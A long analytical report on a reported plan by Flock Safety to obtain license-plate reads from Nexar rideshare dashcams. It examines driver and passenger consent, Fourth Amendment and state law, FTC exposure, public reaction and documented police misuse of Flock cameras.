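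Nexar's policy covers users, website visitors and potential customers, and has few protections for people in passing cars. But each plate read would also have recorded where the driver's own car was and when, and the policy treats her location as her data. So it wouldn't have helped Nexar much to argue that other people's plates aren't her personal data. The policy's exceptions for suspected crimes and public safety wouldn't have helped much either, because they make sense for a particular incident and it would be a stretch to apply them to a continuous supply of plate reads.

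So the privacy policy probably didn't cover the plan as written, but her contract also included Nexar's general terms of service, which may have given the company broader rights.

Some drivers had accepted looser terms under Nexar's previous policy, from November 2023, which allowed it to use footage for "any other lawful purpose". That sounds broad enough to cover plate reading, but Nexar listed only consent and legal obligation as grounds for such use. The March 2024 policy no longer included the phrase.

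The broadest terms were for Rideshare Protect, a subscription for professional drivers in New York City. Drivers who joined under the 2024 terms let Nexar share "any recordings and data (of any kind)" with third parties that had a legitimate business use for them (Nexar, 2024). They also acknowledged that they did "not expect any privacy" in anything they stored or sent through the app. Nexar could plausibly have relied on these terms to give Flock plate reads without a new agreement with the drivers.

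For everyone else, the easiest route was to amend the policy. Nexar promised advance notice of substantial changes, after which "all amendments shall be deemed accepted by you." If the driver from April 2024 had ignored an emailed notice, she could have started collecting plate reads for police under the new terms, though a court might not have accepted her silence as consent.

Techdirt suspected something similar and guessed that Flock was counting on extra boilerplate in ridesharing agreements. The idea is plausible, but the boilerplate would more likely have gone into Nexar's terms, because Nexar controls the cameras' software and data.

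Nexar would also have had to withdraw several public promises. It tells drivers on its help page that the app "does not collect information about other vehicles or individuals" around them. On a page about a finished pilot program with Uber, it promises never to share Uber drivers' data with a third party without authorization or consent. A driver who read these pages would have had good reason to think Nexar had ruled out something like the Flock plan.

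### Could drivers have refused, or been paid?

Nobody knows whether plate reading would have had its own switch in the app, shared the existing switch for blurred images, or had none. A shared switch would have been a poor test of consent, because someone willing to help map potholes may not want to help police track cars.

Another dashcam maker, Nextbase, asks drivers for more specific consent. Its *Road Safety Club Sharing Agreement* asks them to let the company request video of the road from their cameras. It lists the kinds of organizations that may receive the video, including highway agencies, mapping companies and safety agencies that investigate accidents. Nexar could have asked drivers in the same way whether they wanted to share plate reads with police.

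Some rideshare drivers don't own their cameras. For example, the fleet company VGM bought an initial 2,000 Nexar dashcams, starting with its cars in New York, according to a Nexar press release.

On paper, fleet drivers have stronger protection than drivers who buy their own dashcams. Nexar's *TERMS AND CONDITIONS* for fleets require the fleet owner to get any consent that privacy law requires from each driver, keep a record of it, and let the driver withdraw it "at any time and without consequence". When Nexar processes personal data on a fleet's behalf, it may do so only to provide the service, anonymize the data, send it to the fleet's insurer, or comply with the law. Supplying Flock with plate reads doesn't fit any of these purposes. But a driver who depends on the fleet for a car may not feel free to refuse consent. The rules are also looser for data that Nexar collects through its app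 for its own purposes.

There's no evidence that Flock or Nexar planned to pay drivers. The closest thing to payment was a set of discounts for New York drivers in Rideshare Protect. Nexar offered them a $178.95 camera for $75, and those insured by Hereford could get 5% off their liability insurance. Drivers still paid a monthly fee, and the discounts were for joining a safe-driving program, not for supplying data.

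Uber has since shown that a company can ask drivers for data and pay them for it. In October 2025 it announced a pilot in which US drivers could opt in to small tasks for training AI models, such as recording speech or photographing documents. Drivers could earn as much as $1 for uploading a menu, according to Fortune (2025). A similar offer for plate reads would have been possible, but it would have cost money and revealed the plan to hundreds of thousands of people.

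### What Uber and Lyft allow

Uber lets its US drivers use dashcams and give the footage to Uber, police or insurers if something goes wrong on a ride. Drivers must follow local laws on notice and consent. Uber's community guidelines forbid sharing or streaming a person's image or recording on social media or in other public places, online or off.

Lyft's policy is similar. As of April 2024, Lyft's *Safety policies* warned drivers that some places require signs about recording devices and others may ban the devices. Drivers could not broadcast another person's image or recording without that person's "express prior consent", and Lyft could disable the accounts of drivers who did.

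Neither Uber's nor Lyft's rules clearly prohibit plate reading. A plate number is not a person's image, and a database that only police and other customers can search is not public. If Nexar sent the data automatically, the driver also wouldn't be the one sharing it. Nexar's existing public map comes closer to what these rules forbid because anyone can look at it, although the people in it are blurred.

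Still, Uber describes dashcam footage as evidence for when a ride goes wrong, which is a different use from continuously supplying plate reads from ordinary trips. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Best Practices for Rideshare Drivers Using Dashcams*, a guide the think tank wrote with Uber, advises drivers to share recordings only for reasons that "align with the original reason for recording". A driver who followed that advice would not give police plate reads from a camera she had bought for insurance claims. But the guide is only advice, and it is for drivers rather than dashcam makers.

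Nexar and Flock probably didn't need permission from Uber or Lyft. Most rideshare drivers are independent contractors, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026). When the driver owns both the car and the dashcam, the agreement about footage is between the driver and Nexar.

The ride companies might not have noticed the change either. When a driver registers a dashcam with Uber or Lyft, the company learns that the car has a camera, but not what the camera's maker does with the data. Lyft says it has no direct access to drivers' cameras.

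Nexar did have commercial reasons to ask Uber and Lyft, because it has worked with both companies. In the Uber pilot, drivers could send Nexar footage directly to Uber when they reported a safety incident, and Nexar has advertised a partnership with Lyft on driver safety. Those contracts aren't public, but they may have limited how Nexar could use the drivers' data. Uber and Lyft could also have banned plate-reading dashcams from their platforms in response to the plan, and Flock would then have lost plate data from many of the busiest cars.

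Uber puts much tighter limits on recordings made with its own app, but those limits don't apply to a Nexar dashcam in the same car. Uber's Record My Ride feature, available to some drivers, films trips with the driver's phone. The company says in *Why should you record your trips?* that it reviews full recordings only after someone files a safety report, though it may use software to analyze the audio. It may give recordings to police with the appropriate legal process or in an emergency.

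### Passengers

Flock would have needed only video from the road-facing camera to read license plates, so it could have kept passengers' faces and voices out of the system.

Many rideshare drivers also film the cabin, and the rules about notifying passengers mostly concern that footage. New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission requires stickers that read "You will be recorded", according to CBS News. Nexar's *Rideshare Collection* says that when a driver registers a dashcam with Uber, the app automatically tells riders they may be recorded. But registration is optional, at least at Lyft, so a rider might get no notice in a place that doesn't require a sign.

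Even a rider who saw the sticker wouldn't have learned about the plate reading. She would reasonably assume the driver wanted evidence in case of a crash or a fight. In South Africa, Uber lets riders who don't want to be recorded cancel without a fee when a driver has registered a dashcam. That gives them a choice about cabin video, but they couldn't make an informed choice about a plate reader unless the notice mentioned it.

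Nexar may already use some cabin video in ways riders don't expect. It trains on cabin footage that can show how passengers behave, and it doesn't rely on their consent. The Rideshare Protect terms are broad enough to include cabin video too, although only the driver accepted them. There's no sign that Flock wanted this footage.

The plate reads could still have revealed where a passenger went. Suppose a driver picks someone up at home and takes them five miles to a clinic. At 10 plates a mile, the low end of the estimate above, the dashcam would read about 50 plates along the way. At 25 miles an hour, that's about one every 14 seconds, each with the time and the car's location. Anyone who could see all the reads from that camera could follow the route and probably work out where the car had stopped.

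The plate reads wouldn't include the passenger's name, but the pickup address might be enough to guess it. Police could also get the rideshare car's own plate from a fixed Flock camera on the route, use it to find the driver, and then seek the trip record from Uber.

The location masking that Nexar describes covers only places the driver visits often, so it wouldn't have hidden most passengers' homes, which a driver usually visits only once.

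Flock could have reduced the risk by removing the camera's ID from each read and deleting reads near the start and end of a trip. Removing the ID alone wouldn't have been enough, because so few Nexar cars were on the road at any moment that a string of reads a few seconds apart on the same street would usually have come from one car. Flock would also have had to stop customers from searching for all reads in an area. Nobody has reported whether the companies considered any of this.

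### People in passing cars

The people whose plates the dashcams read could not have consented, however the system was designed. They have no contract with Nexar, they don't see the sticker on the Uber's window, and a car can pass them in a second or two. Drivers can learn where a city's fixed cameras are and take another road, but nobody could publish a useful map of moving cameras.

The companies could have offered weaker protections, such as announcing the program, publishing how long they kept the plate reads, and letting people ask to exclude their plates. A car thief could have used an exclusion list to hide a stolen car from police, so Flock would have had to check who owned each car. The list also would have protected only people who had heard of the program, and most people would never have known that a particular Uber had recorded them.

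### Is it fair to reuse drivers' footage?

Supporters could reasonably say that the plan would have used information already public. States require plates so that other people can identify a car, and any police officer can write one down. Drivers chose a connected camera from a company that openly sells road data, and reading plates wouldn't have made the camera worse at recording crashes. A passing dashcam might also have found a stolen car that no fixed camera would see, perhaps one belonging to another Nexar customer.

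Opponents could say that drivers bought the cameras to protect themselves. Los Angeles police recorded 424 rideshare- and taxi-related assaults on drivers and passengers from 2021 through 2023, according to GAO. Nexar warns that a single false complaint can get a driver's account deactivated if there's no footage to refute it. It recommends cloud backup for that reason, so buying a connected camera isn't good evidence that a driver wanted to share data with anyone. If the company used her camera to supply data to police, it would have made her part of an investigation network without asking her, and probably without paying her.

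The argument from choice is fairly weak for the driver who joined in April 2024. She chose a connected camera and could have found the sharing switch in her settings, but the sharing she accepted gave other people blurred images of the road. The plan would have given police a record of where particular cars had been, including her own. That change is large enough that Nexar should have asked her again.

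That plates are public is a better argument, but it does little to answer her objection. She objects that her camera would have collected thousands of plates a month for a purpose she never agreed to, not that someone saw one. When she was off duty, it would also have recorded her neighbors' cars, and perhaps those of friends she was visiting.

Her objection would be much weaker if she had accepted the Rideshare Protect terms, because she would have given Nexar permission to share nearly anything. But few drivers would have understood that permission to include plate reads for police, so it would have been a better defense in a contract dispute than in an argument about fairness.

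Flock and Nexar could have dealt with most of her complaint by asking drivers to opt in, telling them plainly that police would search the data, and paying those who agreed. They would have had fewer cameras, but the drivers would have known what they were agreeing to. This still wouldn't have resolved the problem for her neighbors, because she can't consent for them.

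## Would the plan have been legal?

Flock and Nexar could probably have read plates legally in Georgia and most other states. No federal law specifically bans private companies from photographing license plates in public, and nearly every court has let police search plate-reader databases without a warrant. But judges allowed those searches partly because Flock's cameras, unlike dashcams, stay in one place. Nexar would also have had to break or withdraw promises to its customers, which was probably the plan's biggest legal weakness.

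### From one plate to a record of movements

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches by the government. Police generally conduct a "search" when they intrude on something that a person tries to keep private and that society accepts as private. If what they do isn't a search, they don't need a warrant or even suspicion.

Reading one plate on a public road isn't a search. States require drivers to display plates, and anyone can see them. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a radio transmitter to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't a search either, because the car was in plain view the whole way.

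The law on long-term tracking is different. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone records without a warrant. The records gave his approximate location an average of 101 times a day. The Court held that people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", so getting even seven days of these records was a search.

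The justices were troubled that a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. They also objected that the records covered everyone, not just suspects, and let police look up people's past movements. A plate reader can't track anyone indoors, but it records every car whose plate it reads, and police can search those records weeks later.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* to much shorter periods. Police looking for a bank robber had obtained two hours of location data from Google, which logged phones' locations about every two minutes. The government argued that obtaining so little data was not a search. The Court disagreed and refused to set any minimum. But it said *Knotts* was different, partly because the police in that case had followed a car only on public roads.

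Opponents of plate readers can argue that collecting even a short history of a car's plate reads counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment. Police can answer that the amendment does not protect reads from public roads, however many there are.

### When a private company collects the data

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so Nexar couldn't have violated it by reading plates purely for its own business. Selling the reads to police would have made the question harder.

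Nexar might have become an agent of the police. To decide whether a private party is one, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia, mainly considers whether the government knew about and accepted what the party was doing, and whether the party meant to help police or to serve its own ends (*United States v. Steiger*, 2003). Nexar films roads to sell dashcams and maps, but it would have read plates largely so that police could search them. A court might still have treated profit as Nexar's own purpose. The case for calling Nexar an agent would have been much stronger if a police department had asked for the dashcam reads in its contract.

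Police could instead be conducting the search when they obtain the data, as they did in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, where phone companies and Google had collected the location records for their own reasons. So Flock couldn't have avoided the Fourth Amendment just by pointing out that the cameras were private.

In both of those cases, though, police had demanded the data. The law is less clear when they buy it, which Anne Toomey McKenna, a privacy lawyer, described to Gioino as a "gray area". Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a bill to close this gap, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but it hasn't become law. The Nexar plan would probably have fallen into the same gap, since police would have paid Flock for access rather than ordering Nexar to hand over records.

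### The Norfolk lawsuit

Press accounts of Flock often cite an early ruling in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, a lawsuit by residents against Norfolk, Virginia. Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia let the case go ahead in February 2025, but at that stage he had to interpret the complaint in the residents' favor. He ruled for the city on January 27, 2026, after both sides had gathered evidence.

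In the Institute for Justice lawsuit that revealed how often Flock's cameras had recorded them, Virginia residents Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington argued that the network recorded enough to reconstruct their movements. Norfolk police ran 176 Flock cameras and could see plate reads from 43 more that belonged to others in the city. The police cameras stood in 75 clusters, mostly at busy intersections, in commercial areas and near highway ramps. Norfolk has about 1,700 miles of road, so the cameras covered very little of it.

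Over four and a half months in early 2025, the cameras recorded the two residents' cars about 475 and 325 times. SlashGear reported 849 and 526, possibly because the lower counts include only complete plate reads. Davis used an average of two to three complete reads a day, even though these cars were among the 5% that the cameras recorded most. On days with more than one read, the reads averaged 45 to 50 minutes and a few miles apart.

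Davis held that the residents could sue over the collection of their data even though police had never searched for their plates outside the lawsuit. But he concluded that the network didn't come close to recording the whole of their movements. The phone records in *Carpenter* contained 30 to 50 times as many locations a day.

He also compared the cameras with a surveillance program in Baltimore. A private contractor's planes had filmed about 90% of that city for an estimated 12 hours a day, and police kept the images for 45 days. Although people and cars appeared only as blurred dots, the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Virginia and Maryland, found in 2021 that police needed a warrant to use the images, because they could follow a dot and work out who it was. Davis said Norfolk's network was like those images under a black sheet of paper with 75 holes in it.

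The residents argued that police could fill the gaps with other evidence, such as doorbell videos or a stakeout. Davis rejected this because the private details would then come from the other evidence, not the plate reader.

His comparison with *Carpenter* is persuasive in showing that the cameras missed a lot, but less persuasive in suggesting that they revealed little. Norfolk generally keeps reads for 21 days, so a car read two or three times a day would have 42 to 63 reads on file. Those could easily show when someone usually drives to work, or that they cross town every Sunday morning.

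Davis wrote that plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but his answer for Norfolk was "not today". In a footnote, he added that a camera on every corner might produce something like the GPS tracking that worried five Supreme Court justices in *United States v. Jones* (2012).

The residents' lawyers appealed to the Fourth Circuit in April with Soyfer and Frommer's *Opening Brief of Appellants* (2026). The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed a supporting brief a week later, according to the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk*. The appeal was apparently still pending in late November, when Crow's Nest's *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026) summarized new reporting on it. Norfolk officers had cited "protestor identification" and a stolen pet as reasons for searches.

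Davis's ruling looks more likely to be reversed than it did in January. He relied heavily on the small number of reads, and *Chatrie* has since rejected the idea that police can take a small amount of protected data without conducting a search. The Fourth Circuit could still uphold his ruling on the ground that the cameras record only public roads.

### The courts after *Chatrie*

On October 1, 2026, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma issued the first major ruling against a Flock search since *Chatrie*. A Tulsa County deputy had searched for a car with California plates. According to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026), the deputy entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as the reasons, but had neither seen a violation nor gathered any evidence of a crime. Hill ruled that the search violated the Fourth Amendment and threw out the evidence.

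The deputy's search had returned more than 50 sightings in several states over a month, or just under two a day, slightly fewer than in Norfolk. Hill and Davis therefore disagreed about much more than the number of reads. Hill was reviewing a search that police had run on one driver, had *Chatrie* to rely on, and worried about a nationwide network.

Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, as Smalley (2026) notes in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*. In November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, rejected her reasoning and allowed evidence from a Flock search. He found that the database gave only snapshots of a car's location, according to Sanders (2026) in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*.

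The Alabama decision is a better guide to Georgia because both states are in the Eleventh Circuit. The decision doesn't bind judges in Georgia either, but the Eleventh Circuit may soon settle the question for both states. *Schemel v. City of Marco Island* (2025), a challenge to plate readers at all three bridges onto a Florida island, is on appeal there from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Those cameras can record every car that arrives or leaves, but not where it goes on the island.

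Police are still winning most of these cases, though not always easily. Even before *Chatrie*, a federal judge in the Northern District of Ohio called the issue a "close and difficult constitutional question" in *United States v. Sturdivant*.

### Would moving cameras change the answer?

No court seems to have ruled on anything like the Nexar plan. The table compares it with the systems in the main cases, using the earlier estimates for Nexar.

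| System | Location records | Where it records | Was police use a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norfolk's Flock cameras | 2–3 a day per car | 75 fixed clusters | No |
| Phone records in *Carpenter* | 101 a day per phone | Anywhere, but imprecisely | Yes |
| Google data in *Chatrie* | 720 a day per phone | Anywhere, within about 20 meters | Yes |
| Baltimore's planes | Continuous in daylight | Outdoors, in about 90% of the city | Yes |
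| Nexar dashcams, passing cars | 0.1–0.6 a day per car | Any street a Nexar car uses | Untested |
| Nexar dashcam, driver's own car | About 250 per hour of driving | Wherever the driver goes | Untested |

If only the number of reads mattered, dashcams would pass easily, since they wouldn't have brought Norfolk's network anywhere near *Carpenter*.

The places dashcams record are a bigger problem. Davis stressed that Norfolk's cameras usually couldn't show where a car started a trip, parked or spent the night, which is what dashcams would have been best at showing. The dashcams would have recorded different parts of the city each day, and most of it over several months.

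Lewis also reasoned that a driver must "actively pass by one of the cameras" before the system collects anything. That applies poorly to dashcams, because they can record parked cars.

Flock makes a similar argument. In *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025), it defends its system as one that takes still images "at fixed locations", a defense that would not have applied to dashcams in moving cars.

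Police would still have had a good argument. A car parked on a public street is as visible as one on a highway, and occasional sightings are far from continuous tracking. In August 2025, before *Chatrie* and the Oklahoma ruling, most judges would probably have accepted this argument, at least if Flock deleted the reads after 30 days. They might have been less willing to accept it if Flock had kept the reads for years.

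The driver with the dashcam would have had a stronger legal claim than the people whose plates it read, because each read would also have logged the driver's own location. At about 250 reads an hour, three hours of driving would have produced 750 location records, slightly more than Google collected about one user in a full day. Police who could search the reads by camera could have tracked that driver almost as closely as with GPS.

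The government could reply that the driver chose to share this data with Nexar. Under the third-party doctrine, people often lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to Google's location data, even though users had to switch the feature on. But it reasoned that phones are indispensable to modern life, which is not true of dashcams. A driver who had disclaimed any expectation of privacy by accepting the Rideshare Protect terms would have had a harder case.

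### Is there a right to photograph plates?

The companies' strongest defense against a state ban would have been the First Amendment's protection of free speech. DRN, which collects plate reads from repossession agents, has already tried this argument.

In 2013, Utah and Arkansas passed laws that banned most private use of plate readers. DRN and its sister company Vigilant sued both states the next year. They argued that anyone may photograph a plate in public, and that collecting and sharing that information is a form of speech. They could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for drug marketing.

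Neither case produced a ruling on that argument. Utah changed its law to let private companies collect plate reads, and DRN dropped its suit. In 2015, the Eighth Circuit ruled that DRN couldn't challenge the Arkansas ban by suing the state's governor and attorney general, because they didn't enforce it. The law left enforcement to lawsuits by people who claimed the cameras had harmed them. Arkansas could therefore keep its ban, and a company that read plates from dashcams there would have risked such lawsuits.

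DRN's argument is fairly strong against a complete ban, since it would be odd if a tourist could photograph a street full of cars but a company couldn't. It is weaker against narrower rules on how long a company keeps plate reads or whether it may sell them to police, because a state can defend those as protection against tracking rather than a limit on photography. But even those rules could be challenged under *Sorrell*, which treated the sale of data as speech.

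A state can also avoid much of this problem by regulating the police. Utah's amended law generally required officers to get a warrant or court order for plate reads held by private companies. Nexar could have collected reads under a law like that, but Flock couldn't simply have added them to the database that officers search every day.

The First Amendment wouldn't have excused Nexar from keeping its promises to drivers, either.

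### Was there really no federal law in the way?

Jalopnik claimed that no federal law would prevent the plan. This is right in that Congress has never passed a law on private plate readers. The closest law is probably the Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994, which restricts the release of personal information from state motor-vehicle records, such as the name and address of a plate's registered owner. It doesn't stop anyone from photographing the plate.

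But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices of almost any kind. If Nexar had started supplying Flock with plate reads while its website still told drivers that the app didn't collect information about other vehicles, the FTC would have had a straightforward deception case.

Nexar could have changed its website first, but this might not have been enough. In 2004 the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, for loosening its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it had already collected. In 2024 the agency warned companies that quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of customers' data could be unfair or deceptive. A policy change that drivers "accepted" by ignoring an email is the kind of change the agency warned about.

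The FTC's case against General Motors gave Nexar's lawyers an even closer comparison. In January 2025, seven months before Flock wrote the presentation, the FTC accused the carmaker of collecting and selling drivers' precise locations and driving behavior without adequate consent. General Motors settled and agreed to get drivers' clear consent before collecting this data.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this law, but it can order the company to stop and then seek fines if the company disobeys. Drivers can't sue under the law themselves. The FTC would have had a harder case on behalf of people in passing cars, who had bought nothing from Nexar and mostly hadn't read its promises.

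So Jalopnik's claim is too broad. Federal law wouldn't have banned the plan outright, but it gave Nexar a strong reason to ask drivers to opt in, and many would presumably have said no.

### Georgia

Georgia's 2018 plate-reader statute mainly covers what police do with the data. They may use it only for law-enforcement purposes and must generally delete it within 30 months, about 30 times as long as Flock's default retention period when it wrote the presentation. Police may share the data with other agencies for law-enforcement purposes, and it is exempt from public records requests.

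Anyone who obtains police plate data under false pretenses, or for another purpose, commits a crime. Georgia authorities arrested and charged at least 14 people with misusing the cameras between January and late August 2026, according to *GOP lawmakers call for more oversight of license plate cameras* (Homan, 2026).

The statute doesn't ban private plate readers. Flock told the attorney general's office that hundreds of Georgia businesses and homeowners' associations were already in its network, which suggests the company believed private use was legal. The statute also doesn't distinguish between cameras in cars and cameras on poles.

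Virginia limits police use of license plate readers in ways that Georgia did not. Under a Virginia law that took effect in July 2025, police must usually delete reads after 21 days and can share them only with other agencies in the state. They can search the reads only for certain reasons, such as a reasonable suspicion that someone has committed a crime. Under those rules, Norfolk police couldn't have put their own reads into a national pool.

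In August 2025, Flock and Nexar could probably have legally read plates from dashcams in Georgia, stored the results and let police search them without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment was a risk mainly for the police, because courts might have excluded their evidence. Georgia also had no general consumer-privacy law that would have required Nexar to get drivers' consent.

Georgia's attorney general enforces the Fair Business Practices Act, which bans deceptive business practices. If Nexar had misled Georgia drivers about the plate reading, the attorney general's office, which received Flock's presentation, could have sued Nexar.

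### California

California regulates private plate readers directly through a 2015 law, SB 34. The law covers databases of plate reads from "mobile or fixed cameras", so it would almost certainly have applied to the dashcams. A company that operates such a system must protect the data and publish a policy explaining the system's purpose, how long the company keeps the data and who can get it. The company must also keep a record of searches.

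People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $2,500 each. If 10,000 drivers won such claims, the companies would owe at least $25 million. The companies would no doubt have argued that merely recording a driver caused no harm. There might also have been a dispute over whether Nexar, Flock or both counted as the operator.

SB 34 doesn't require anyone's consent, so Flock and Nexar could have met much of it by publishing a detailed policy. California's general privacy law would have been harder to satisfy. It treats precise location as sensitive. It also limits companies to uses of personal data that are reasonably necessary for the purpose they collected it for, or for another purpose compatible with what customers would expect. A driver who bought a dashcam for insurance claims could argue that supplying police with plate reads wasn't necessary for that purpose or compatible with what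 customers would expect.

California's constitution also protects privacy, and people can enforce that right against companies as well as the government. But Reason reports that the day after the Oklahoma ruling, a judge dismissed a lawsuit challenging San Jose's plate readers under the state constitution, so a similar challenge to Flock's plan would have been unlikely to succeed.

Sharing the plate reads would also have been contested. Under SB 34, California police may share their reads only with other public agencies, and the state attorney general interprets this to mean agencies within California. In October 2025 the attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for sharing reads with police in other states. But the rule covers reads held by public agencies, so if Nexar had sent plate reads from Los Angeles straight to Flock, police in Georgia might have been able to search them without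 any California department sharing them.

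## How did Uber, Lyft, drivers and officials respond?

Uber, Lyft and Nexar don't seem to have commented publicly on the presentation, and none of the coverage includes a comment from the Georgia attorney general's office. Most of the reaction came from journalists, several of whom already distrusted Flock because police officers had used its cameras to stalk people. Flock has lost contracts over that wider dispute, and in August 2026 it announced stricter rules for police searches. Some of the rules would probably have covered plate reads from dashcams, but others make sense only for cameras that a police department controls.

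### The companies, the attorney general and the drivers

Uber, Lyft and Nexar did not answer 404 Media's questions in August 2026, according to The Next Web. None of them appears to have made a statement since.

Uber and Lyft's silence isn't good evidence that they knew about the plan. If they didn't know, they could easily have said so, but Flock had already said that the deal never happened, so a reply would mostly have prolonged news coverage that mentioned them.

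Nexar's silence is harder to excuse, because the plan involved its own customers' cameras and the company had answered Cox's questions in 2025. Nexar still promises on its website that government tools can't use its network to track individuals. It hasn't explained how it could have kept that promise while supplying Flock with plate reads, or whether it would consider a similar deal in future.

It isn't public whether Flock gave the presentation as planned, whether anyone in the attorney general's office asked about Nexar, or whether the office bought anything. The office had good reason to ask about Nexar, since it enforces the state consumer-protection law that Nexar might have broken. The office's emails with Flock from August 2025 would probably answer these questions, and anyone in Georgia could request them, as Hunyar requested the presentation.

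No drivers' union or association appears in the coverage. The only response from the drivers' side seems to be a short item in The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, a newsletter for rideshare drivers. The item warned drivers that a dashcam bought for protection can also collect data for someone else, and reminded them of the 2025 breach.

The newsletter put the item fourth, after Uber's relationship with Waymo and both companies' earnings. That order was reasonable because the deal was no longer going ahead and drivers had no setting to change, while driverless taxis may eventually take their work. Drivers might have reacted much more strongly if the program had been running in their cars.

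### What commentators objected to

Carscoops objected mainly to the use of private citizens' cars. It acknowledged that many people dislike cameras on poles, but called a network of private cars quietly gathering data "something else entirely". Techdirt described the plan as "hijacking" drivers' cameras and stressed that many of these drivers are underpaid gig workers. Both objections would be much weaker if drivers knowingly joined the program and were paid for it.

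Aued (2026), in *Sometimes It Feels Somebody's Watching Monday's Headlines*, a news roundup for the transport site Streetsblog, added the complaints that hackers could easily get into the cameras and that Flock could sell the data to repossession agencies. Hacking is a fair worry after a single key exposed the recordings of Nexar's customers. DRN's business shows that repossession agencies would want the data, but the quoted passage from the presentation doesn't suggest that Flock planned to sell it to them.

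Other writers judged the plan by what police had done with Flock's existing cameras. Wieland began with an officer who used them to stalk a former girlfriend after she had changed her identity to escape him. The plan could have made such stalking easier, because dashcams would have been better than fixed cameras at finding parked cars, including one outside a victim's new home.

Vandalism probably wasn't Flock's original motive for pursuing dashcams, because the company was already talking to Nexar in August 2025, when the backlash was much smaller. That is a reason to doubt the speculation in Tom's Guide that attacks on camera poles could push Flock toward dashcams.

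Dashcams also couldn't replace Flock's pole-mounted cameras. By the earlier estimates, Flock would need roughly 1.4 to 7 million dashcams to match the number of plate reads from its fixed network, and Nexar has 350,000.

Public anger could also make a dashcam deal harder to reach. Vandals wouldn't be able to find the cameras, but drivers could unplug them or switch to another brand. Flock has already dropped one plan to connect its system to other people's cameras. Flock Safety's *An Update on Ring Partnership* (2026) attributed that decision to discussions with customers, public officials and community groups, although Ring had given a different reason.

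### How often have police misused the cameras?

No complete count of unauthorized use by police exists. Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that by early August 2026, The Washington Post had found nearly 50 cases nationwide of police officers charged with or accused of it. Many had allegedly tracked relatives or current or former partners. The Institute for Justice, which counts only cases of romantic stalking with plate readers, has found at least 20 in recent years, Silva (2026) reports in *What to know about Flock Safety*.

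Georgia has had an unusual number of cases. By November 16, the Atlanta station WSB-TV had reported on at least 40 Georgia officers who had been arrested or investigated (*2 former officers arrested, accused of misusing Flock cameras*, 2026). In late September, Wieland put the number of officers arrested and fired at 17. The higher figure includes officers who were only under investigation, so the two can't be used to measure a rise in arrests.

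The Georgia Bureau of Investigation (GBI) made many of the arrests. It doesn't seem to have published a total, but seven announcements cover 14 people in two months, including five former Albany officers (GBI, 2026).

| Announcement | People arrested | Where they had worked |
|---|---|---|
| GBI, July 6 | 5 | Albany police |
| GBI, July 23 | 1 | Conyers police |
| GBI, August 7 | 1 | Polk County police |
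| GBI, August 12 | 1 | Dallas, Georgia, police |
| GBI, August 21 | 4 | Savannah police |
| GBI, August 27 | 1 | Covington police |
| GBI, September 1 | 1 | Georgia Department of Corrections |

The 14 people have been charged but not convicted. At least three weren't police officers: a dispatch supervisor, a 911 director and a community service specialist. The dispatch supervisor allegedly opened the system more than 30 times between April and July for reasons unrelated to police work. The Polk County officer had been working on a drug task force that the GBI manages.

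The wave of arrests is probably due more to better detection than to a sudden rise in misuse. In late April, Flock introduced Audit Assistance, a tool that flags unusual searches for a police department administrator to review. The Conyers and Savannah cases both began with internal audits. In the Dallas case, the alleged searches took place in 2024 and 2025, but the department didn't ask the GBI to investigate until July 2026.

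Flock deserves some credit for the tool, but the Dallas case suggests that misuse could go unnoticed for a year or more before police started looking for it. Michael Soyfer, an Institute for Justice lawyer, told Silva that the known stalking cases were probably "the tip of the iceberg", because a victim had alerted the department in most of them.

Audits haven't yet produced a reliable rate of misuse. Atlanta police flagged about 79 of the 115,578 searches they had audited since the start of 2026, or 0.07%. In Hall County, northeast of Atlanta, the sheriff's office flagged 85 of 758, or 11%, according to ABC News.

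The two agencies must have chosen or flagged searches very differently, since Hall County's deputies probably weren't 160 times as likely to misuse the system. Hall County later connected some of its flagged searches to legitimate work, including homicide investigations. In early December, it was still unclear whether any of Atlanta's flagged searches had broken the rules.

Some misuse is unrelated to stalking. An internal investigation at the University of Georgia's police department found that an IT employee had run 85 unauthorized searches about a theft at a private business and a hit-and-run involving his wife. He had administrative access to the system but no authority to investigate crimes.

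### Cancelled contracts

By mid-August, more than 50 agencies or local governments had cancelled, suspended or rejected a contract in 2026, or switched off their cameras, according to DeFlock's tracker, which Rankin and Lauer cite. Axios reported 23 cases since July, citing the same tracker. If both figures are right, the pace roughly tripled, from about five a month in the first half of the year to about 15 a month since July. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* gives a higher total, more than 80 communities, but it doesn't give a starting date, so the total may include earlier years.

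DeFlock wants the cameras removed, so it has an incentive to find as many cancellations as it can. But these decisions are usually public, so its list is fairly easy to check.

Flock says it has more than 5,000 police customers, so 50 departures would be at most about 1% of them. Some of the communities on the list never had a contract. But counting agencies understates the losses, because a few of the customers that left were large cities.

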